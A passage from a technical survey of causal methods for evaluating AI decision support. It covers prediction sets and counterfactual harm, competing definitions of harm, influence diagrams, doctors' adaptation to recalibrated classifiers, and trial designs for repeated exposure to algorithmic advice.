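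The procedure is more awkward under interventional monotonicity because the upper bound on harm has two parts, and lengthening the list lowers the first but raises the second. The hospital therefore divides its limit between them. The first part then sets the smallest acceptable λ and the second sets the largest, and there may be no λ that satisfies both. In the example above, the second part reaches 23% at λ = 1, when the list contains every label. A hospital with a limit of 10% could then not certify even the policy of letting its doctors choose from every label, although that policy does no harm by definition.

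The experiments again used distorted photographs, and the data included 32,431 answers that 145 people gave without lists. Straitouri and colleagues tried five classifiers. Every system that restricted people's choice caused some harm. On the most distorted photographs in the analysis, where people alone were right 77.1% of the time, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. On clearer photographs, there was hardly any conflict between improving accuracy and limiting harm.

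For most of this analysis, Straitouri and colleagues used a statistical model of how people choose to estimate people's accuracy with lists. The real answers from the earlier study followed the same trend. But the harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity, so they measure only how often the list omitted a correct answer that the person would have found unaided. Under the weaker assumption, the gap between the bounds on harm was often large.

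The method treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and it limits only the average harm. An average of 2% could mean no harm to most patients and 20% harm to the tenth who have unusual symptoms.

### Harm compared with what?

Straitouri and colleagues adapted their definition of harm from Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson's *Counterfactual Harm*, which compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. The harm of an action is the expected amount by which the default would have left the person better off, where cases in which the default would have left them worse off count as zero.

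Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If no treatment is the default, the first does no harm, but the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues propose giving harm extra weight when choosing between actions, which amounts to using a counterfactual utility of the kind discussed earlier.

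They also apply this to the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have responded to other doses, which trial data can't confirm.

For prediction sets, Richens and colleagues' definition would start from the answer a doctor gave with the list and compare it with the answer she would have given alone. Straitouri and colleagues start from her unaided answer. They argue that this is more practical because nobody has to deploy a possibly harmful system to measure its harm.

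The two definitions differ only in the harm they assign to individual cases. In the 100-image example, the list omits the correct answer for five images, two of which the person would have got right alone. Someone who sees only the five wrong answers would assign each a harm of 2/5. Someone who starts from the unaided answers would assign a harm of 1 to two of the images and 0 to the other three. Either way, the total harm is 2 across the 100 images. Because the average harm for the same people and cases is the same under both definitions, data collected before deployment can be used to estimate it under either one.

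Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, disagree with Richens and colleagues more deeply. They define harm in a single case with a known causal model. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse than a default level of utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test of causation lets one hold other variables at their actual values. They add a third condition for strict harm, that the alternative would not really have led to something worse.

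Holding variables fixed helps when one cause pre-empts another. In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so under a simple comparison of the two outcomes, it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so they conclude that the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues get the same answer in such cases by counting only the harm that travels along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the analyst too free to choose paths that give the desired result.

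Three other cases divide the two definitions.

| Case | Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows guidelines and the drug causes a rare, severe reaction | No harm if following guidelines is the default, but harm if no treatment is | Harm |
| An officer leaves a drowning soldier, whom an enemy then shoots. Had the officer tried to help, another enemy would have shot the soldier | No harm | Harm |
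| A self-driving car hits a fence and injures its passenger, but doing nothing would have caused a worse crash | No harm overall compared with doing nothing | Harm, but not strict harm |

Beckers and colleagues raised the first case as a counterexample. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is comparing it with no treatment, so no treatment should be the default. They raised the second case in return. If one holds fixed that the other enemy never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of death. Richens and colleagues consider this a false accusation, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

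In the third case, the passenger might say that he could have steered to safety if the car had alerted him. If alerting him counts as one of the car's options, hitting the fence is strict harm. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the disagreement is about which options to count, and they don't try to settle who is right.

Whether a prediction set does harm also depends on the alternatives it is compared with. Suppose a doctor is wrong alone and wrong with a list of three diseases, but would have been right with a list of two. Compared with her unaided answer, the list of three did no harm. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the list of three did harm if the hospital could have used the list of two and the default utility is that of a right decision. If the default utility is instead that of her unaided decision, the list of three did no harm under either approach.

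Beckers and colleagues describe such a dispute. A system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with the probable result of a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. They disagree about the default, so better data on what the doctor would have done would not resolve the dispute.

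The comparison with the unaided doctor has a practical advantage for setting a limit on harm in advance, because a hospital can record her decisions before it introduces the system. But once everyone uses lists, unaided decisions become rare, and the skills behind them may change.

### Lists of actions and lists drawn up by people

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from single labels to sequences of decisions, in which each action changes the situation for the next. In its structural causal model, an AI agent scores the possible actions at each step. The system offers the best action and any others whose scores, after a small random boost, come within a margin ε of the best score. The person then chooses one of these actions.

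This method needs no monotonicity assumption. The random boost makes each list's probability change gradually with ε, so the average result for one margin is evidence about nearby ones. The search algorithm tries the midpoints of wide ranges, discards ranges that do much worse than the best, and halves the others.

The theoretical guarantee is loose. With the experiment's settings, the limit on how fast average reward can change with ε is about 1.6 million times the largest reward possible in one step. The algorithm ran with a limit of 150.

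In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step they chose which burning tile to put out, and the reward was minus the number of tiles that caught fire. At the best margin, the average reward of people with restricted choices was 29.65% better than that of people playing without restrictions and 2.31% better than the AI agent's. Any improvement over the agent is notable because the agent alone did far better than people alone. However, the researchers chose the best of dozens of margins using the same games, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. They also did not measure how often the restriction made a good player do worse.

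*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reverses the order by having the person draw up a list first and the AI refine it. The aim is to add true outcomes the person missed, without causing counterfactual harm. This harm is a property of the refined list, so measuring it doesn't require a model of how the person would later choose from that list.

All these lists of labels are based on the assumption that the true label is the same whatever the person decides. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) deals with outcomes that depend on the action, such as advanced disease in five years. Its method produces a separate list of possible outcomes for each action and recommends the action whose worst listed outcome is least bad. For example, if the list for an early test contains "healthy" and "mild disease", and the list for no test also contains "advanced disease",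 the method recommends the test. The coverage guarantee has to account for this recommendation rule, because the rule determines which potential outcome occurs and therefore which list has to contain it.

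## When changing the classifier changes the decision maker

Predicting the effect of showing a doctor a different number relies on autonomy, often called modularity, which is the assumption that the other assignments stay the same. This assumption is safe for f_Y in the early-test model, because updating a classifier doesn't change who has the disease. It is much less safe for the decision policy π, which a doctor develops by working with a particular classifier.

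### A recalibrated display and an old habit

Suppose three equally common kinds of patient have disease rates of 30%, 60% and 80%. An overconfident classifier displays 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for them, respectively. The doctor relies on the display alone and has learned from experience to test at 0.8 or above. The hospital then recalibrates the classifier to display the true rates. The last three columns give the share of right decisions.

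| Share with the disease | Old display | New display | Old display, cut-off 0.8 | New display, cut-off 0.8 | New display, cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All patients | | | 70% | 63.3% | 70% |

If the doctor keeps her rule, she stops testing the middle group and her accuracy falls from 70% to 63.3%. Once she learns a new cut-off, her accuracy returns to 70%. She can't do better, because the old display already gave each kind of patient a different number and she knew how to read it.

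Recalibration does help a newcomer. Someone who took the old display at face value would test at 0.5 or above, which means testing everybody, and would be right in 56.7% of cases. With the new display, the same cut-off gives 70% accuracy. But once the experienced doctor has also moved to 0.5, restoring the old display would lower her accuracy from 70% to 56.7%, a larger drop than the update caused.

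If the disease can be detected only by the test, the experienced doctor may never relearn her cut-off, because she no longer tests anyone at 0.6. The card-game experiment on alignment could not measure how much switching harms decisions, because each player saw only one kind of display.

### Decisions without a fixed rule

Influence diagrams deal with this problem by leaving the decision rule open. Decision analysts developed them to help people choose well, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict how a system trained to pursue an objective will behave. Such a diagram has three kinds of node:

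- Structure nodes are quantities that the world produces, such as Y, H and B.
- Decision nodes are choices, such as T. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows that quantity when choosing.
- Utility nodes, such as U, are what the decision maker wants to be high. No arrows lead out of them.

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) specifies noise and an assignment for every node except the decision. Choosing a policy supplies the missing assignment and turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM. To model the assisted doctor as a SCIM, we delete the assignment T = π(H, B, W) and keep only the arrows from H and B into T.

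The effect of recalibration now depends on when it happens. If the hospital replaces f_B after the doctor has chosen her policy, the answer is 63.3%. If it replaces f_B before she chooses, she picks the best policy for the new display, and the answer is 70%.

A SCIM also lets us define precisely when a piece of information is useful. Everitt and colleagues call an observation material if removing its arrow into the decision lowers the highest utility any policy can achieve. Both confidences in the earlier six-cell table are material.

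An observation cannot be material if the arrows imply that it is independent of the utility given the decision and everything else the decision maker observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that whenever the standard graphical test for this independence doesn't rule an observation out, some model with the same arrows makes that observation material, so no test based on the graph alone could rule out more.

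When the test is applied to advice, it matters that the doctor's policy takes H as an input instead of X. If T had arrows from X, V and B, and the classifier computed B from X alone, the test would rule B out.

Everitt and colleagues also ask which changes in the world an optimal decision would respond to. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. A predictor that uses the school therefore has an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not an input. It has no incentive to respond to gender, which doesn't affect grades in this example.

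The same reasoning applies to the doctor. If an older scanner makes the classifier display higher numbers, even the best policy based on H and B may lead her to test more of the patients scanned on it. One remedy, also visible in the diagram, is to tell her which scanner took the image so that she can discount the number.

All these results assume that the decision maker follows the best possible policy. That is a reasonable approximation for a well-trained machine-learning system, but a doctor may take months to adjust to an updated classifier, and a SCIM does not describe that adjustment.

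### When someone else chooses the display

A SCIM with one decision treats the display as part of the environment, but in practice a developer or hospital chooses it, often with its own goals in mind. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, trace the combination of causal models with game theory to Koller and Milch, who gave each decision and utility in an influence diagram to a particular agent. Structural causal games add the assignments and noise of an SCM to these diagrams. Researchers have used this family of models to define what it means for an AI system to deceive or manipulate people.

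Suppose a vendor chooses the display for the three kinds of patient above and earns a fee for every test. The doctor knows how the display works, has no other information, and wants to be right as often as possible. With the calibrated display, she tests two thirds of patients and is right 70% of the time. If the vendor displays the same number for everybody, she knows only that 56.7% of patients have the disease. That is more than half, so she does best by testing everyone. The vendor then earns 50% more, and she is right only 56.7% of the time.

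Neither the vendor nor the doctor can gain by changing their policy alone, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. The doctor is not fooled and adapts perfectly to the display, but she cannot recover information that the display leaves out. A model with a fixed f_B could describe the loss, but it couldn't predict that the vendor would change the display because of the fee.

### Limited slots and imperfect memory

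Another extension of SCIMs, Benthall and Lujan's structural causal decision model, lets a decision's constraints depend on its causes. It also allows open inputs, which have no assignment or probability distribution until another model supplies one. One could therefore build a model of the doctor once and connect it to different classifiers. A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time, carrying some quantities from one round to the next and using a discount variable to set how much later rounds count.

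This matters for the number of free test slots, which the original SCM leaves implicit in W. Suppose one slot is left, two patients are still to come, and for each patient the calibrated display shows 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. Compared with not testing, testing a patient whose displayed probability is p changes the chance of a right decision by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is −0.4, 0.2 or 0.6.

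We solve the problem backwards, starting with the second patient. If the slot is still free then, the doctor will use it at 0.6 or 0.8, so before she sees that patient it is worth (0 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.27. Testing the first patient at 0.6 gains only 0.2, so she should save the slot, but at 0.8 she should use it. The cut-off of 0.8, which was a mistake after recalibration, is now correct for the first patient.

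Benthall and Lujan use the same backward method for a consumer who decides how much to spend and save, where savings are the only link between the two periods. The quantity carried forward can also be a memory. The modeller can write any rule for how memory forms, including one in which people learn slowly or forget, whereas standard models of repeated decisions with incomplete information assume that people update their beliefs rationally. The doctor's cut-off could then drift from 0.8 towards 0.6 as she gains experience. The framework covers only one decision maker so far, its examples come from economics, and someone would still have to measure how doctors learn.

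### A doctor who learns from the prediction

Besides adapting to how the classifier reports its confidence, the doctor may use its prediction to draw conclusions about the treatment itself. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. The right decision can depend on how the patients in the model's training data were treated. If they received minimal treatment, a heavy treatment might extend this patient's life, but if they received the heaviest treatment, palliative care may be kinder.

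The framework represents this as two steps. The doctor starts with beliefs about past patients, including how doctors treated them and how well the treatment worked. She knows what kind of model made the prediction, which features it uses and how many patients it learned from, but has not seen their data.

1. She sees the prediction for a new patient and updates all these beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. She uses the updated beliefs to estimate the effect of treatment on this patient, and treats if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold.

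Nyberg and colleagues then compare the patient's true expected outcome with the outcome had she decided from her original beliefs.

In their main simulation, X is body weight, T is the dose of a drug, and Y is months of survival. Apart from noise, the data come from

T = 0.125X + 2 and Y = 12 − 0.1X + sT,

where s, the survival gained per unit of dose, is 1. The prediction model estimates Y from X alone, using 1,000 past patients. The doctor chooses between doses of 10 and 20, and gives the higher dose if she expects it to add more than five months. It really adds ten, so the higher dose is right.

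A simplified calculation with these equations shows how the prediction can help or harm. A patient with X = 80 would have received an average dose of 12 in the past and survived 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months, so the model predicts 16. Suppose the doctor is certain that the average past dose for such patients was d. She infers from 4 + s × d = 16 that s = 12/d.

| Her original belief about s | Her belief about the past dose d | Her dose without the prediction | s after seeing the prediction | Her dose with the prediction |
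|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (wrong) | 12 (right) | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 (right) | 30 (wrong) | 20 | 0.4 | 10 |

In the top row, the prediction corrects her mistake and the patient gains ten months. In the bottom row, she was right about the drug and wrong only about the records. She concludes that the drug must be weak if such large doses led to only 16 months of survival, so the patient loses ten months. In this version, harm begins when she believes past doses were more than twice their true level.

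The full simulations let the doctor be uncertain about all these quantities, and change the average of one belief at a time. The results follow the same pattern:

- A wrong belief about the treatment effect is corrected if her other beliefs are right, and outcomes improve.
- Some wrong beliefs about past treatment make outcomes worse than without the prediction.
- Wrong beliefs about how long patients survive apart from weight and treatment can also distort her estimate, but they had to be very extreme to change her decision.
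- Wrong beliefs about the distribution of X caused harm when the prediction model had the wrong form. Even a moderate error was then enough.

Adding up to 32 features made almost no difference.

Calibration doesn't prevent this harm. The prediction of 16 months is correct for patients treated as they were in the past, but the doctor is wrong about what that treatment was. Better reasoning wouldn't prevent it either, since the simulated doctor already updates perfectly. Nyberg and colleagues recommend documenting how past patients were treated and training users accordingly. They also suggest that before introducing a model, a hospital could ask clinicians for their beliefs, simulate their decisions, and correct any belief that would lead to harm.

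The evidence comes from simulations with linear equations and normally distributed noise, and real doctors are not perfect Bayesians. The simulations show that decision support can harm even an ideal reasoner, but not how often it harms patients. They also stop after one prediction, while a doctor who uses a system every day has many chances to change how they make decisions.

### The effects of repeated exposure

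Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects of showing people advice again and again. Suppose we measure how often doctors are right on their 50th patient, and the answer depends on when they saw advice:

| Advice shown | Right decisions on the 50th patient |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| Only on the 50th patient | 78% |
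| On all 50 patients | 74% |
| On the first 49 patients only | 66% |

With these invented numbers, the effects are as follows.

- The global effect compares always with never: 74 − 70 = 4 points.
- The immediate effect compares advice for the first time with never: 78 − 70 = 8 points.
- The habituation effect compares always with the first time: 74 − 78 = −4 points.
- The skilling effect compares losing the advice after 49 patients with never having had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points. A negative value means that doctors have lost skill.

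The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Reporting only the global effect of 4 points would hide that the advice was twice as useful at first. For the experienced doctor, switching to the recalibrated display has an immediate effect of −6.7 points and a habituation effect of +6.7 points once she has relearned her cut-off, so the global effect is zero.

If advice does harm at first and helps later, doctors could practise on training cases before using it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, doctors may be following it blindly or may have begun to ignore it. The four effects don't show which explanation is correct, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the doctors.

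Many trials randomise advice separately for each case, as the court in Dane County did. This makes the cases comparable, but the decision maker has then seen advice in only about half of the earlier ones. Wang and Baiocchi work out the consequences in a model where doctors agree with an algorithm more often as they get used to it. Suppose the algorithm is right 90% of the time, so that agreeing with it instead of disagreeing raises the chance of a right decision from 10% to 90%. Suppose also that seeing advice immediately raises agreement by 10 percentage points, and that constant exposure raises it by up to 20 more.

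If doctors always saw the advice, the eventual gain in accuracy would be 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. In a trial that shows it half the time, doctors develop only half the habit, so the estimate is 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. Running the trial longer does not remove this error. If doctors instead grow tired of wrong alerts, the trial overestimates the gain, because it shows them fewer alerts and so tires them less. Among algorithms that are better than chance, the error from alert fatigue is largest for one that is right 75% of the time. A more accurate algorithm gives doctors fewer wrong alerts to tire of, and agreeing with a less accurate one makes less difference to their accuracy.

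Imai and colleagues tested the Dane County data for effects of one case on later ones and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect them.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomises doctors instead of cases. Some doctors always see the advice, some never do, and the rest either start or stop seeing it at staggered times. Every effect is then a difference between groups at the same point in the trial.

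They also calculate how many doctors each group needs to keep the worst-case error low. In a trial with two decisions per doctor, the "never" group appears in three of the four comparisons, the "always" and "starts later" groups in two each, and the "loses it" group in one. The best group sizes are proportional to the square roots of these counts, which puts 31% of the doctors in the "never" group, 25% in each of the "always" and "starts later" groups, and 18% in the "loses it" group.

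However, the estimate of the global effect is less precise. In simulations of growing agreement, randomising each case gave the smaller overall error unless the trial had more than about 175 doctors when habituation was strong, or 3,678 when it was weak. A hospital that cares only about the global effect can assign each doctor to always or never see advice, which uses the available doctors more efficiently. Doctors may also influence one another, in which case the trial may have to randomise whole clinics.

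Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for changes in behaviour over time. Their own design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, so it does not directly cover systems that are updated during a trial or that adapt to each user.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can produce

Randomising doctors can measure average effects, but many questions about assisted decisions concern what the same doctor would have done for the same patient under different conditions. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, show that some experiments can provide data on such counterfactuals, which researchers used to assume was impossible. They call a counterfactual distribution realisable if an experimenter can draw samples from it through a sequence of physical actions. Some realisable counterfactuals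 cannot be identified even from a randomised trial.

The main constraint is that a unit, such as a patient, can go through each mechanism only once. Once a patient has taken a drug, we cannot observe how that patient would have responded without it. But an experimenter can sometimes give different versions of the same information to different mechanisms. In one example, auditors want to know whether a speeding-ticket system penalises red cars. They edit the video to turn a blue car red, so the system receives footage of a red car even though the other drivers reacted to a blue one.

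Park and Lee apply this to a physician and an AI tool that assess the same patient. X is the patient's report of their health, H is the physician's assessment and B is the AI's score. A reporting interface gives the physician a report x of the patient's current health, and gives the AI a report x′ of the health the patient might have after taking up regular exercise. The outcome shows what would happen if the physician responded to x and the AI to x′. The experiment is possible because the physician and the AI each assess the patient once.

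An ordinary intervention on X would give both the same report. Allowing the reports to differ adds options without removing any, so the best pair of reports leads to an average outcome at least as good as the best single report.

The experiment cannot be run if the physician reads the AI's score before forming her own assessment. Her assessment under report x now requires the AI's score under x, but the experiment also requires its score under x′, so the AI would have to assess the same patient twice with different inputs. Park and Lee use this pattern of arrows to illustrate the general test. If experimenters can alter every input separately, a counterfactual is realisable exactly when it does not require two conflicting runs of the same mechanism.

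The rule is stricter than necessary for software, because a hospital can run a program on the same record as often as it likes. The doctor is the real obstacle, since she cannot form a first impression twice. Applied to the counterfactuals discussed earlier, the test gives these results:

| Counterfactual | What would have to happen twice | Realisable? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome of testing patients whom the doctor intended not to test | Nothing | Yes |
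| Her decisions for one patient at displays of 0.2 and 0.8 | Her decision | No |
| Her answers for one patient with and without a prediction set | Her answer | No |
| One patient's outcomes with and without treatment | The course of the disease | No |

A doctor who answers before seeing the prediction set has already committed to an answer when she is asked again after seeing it. Her second answer may differ from the one she would have given had she seen the set first.

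The top row of the table requires an experimenter to interrupt the doctor just before she acts. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this procedure, in which the experimenter records her intended choice and then assigns the actual decision at random. In the casino example, subtraction gave the same information without an interruption because there were only two machines. With three, two unknown win rates would remain for each machine, and the overall average would not separate them. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies what else one can identify or bound with such data.

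These experiments also depend on modularity. Altering the report a physician sees is informative only if she assesses the altered report as she would a genuine one. If she learns that some reports have been altered, she may give all of them less weight, and the experiment would then measure how she treats reports she distrusts.
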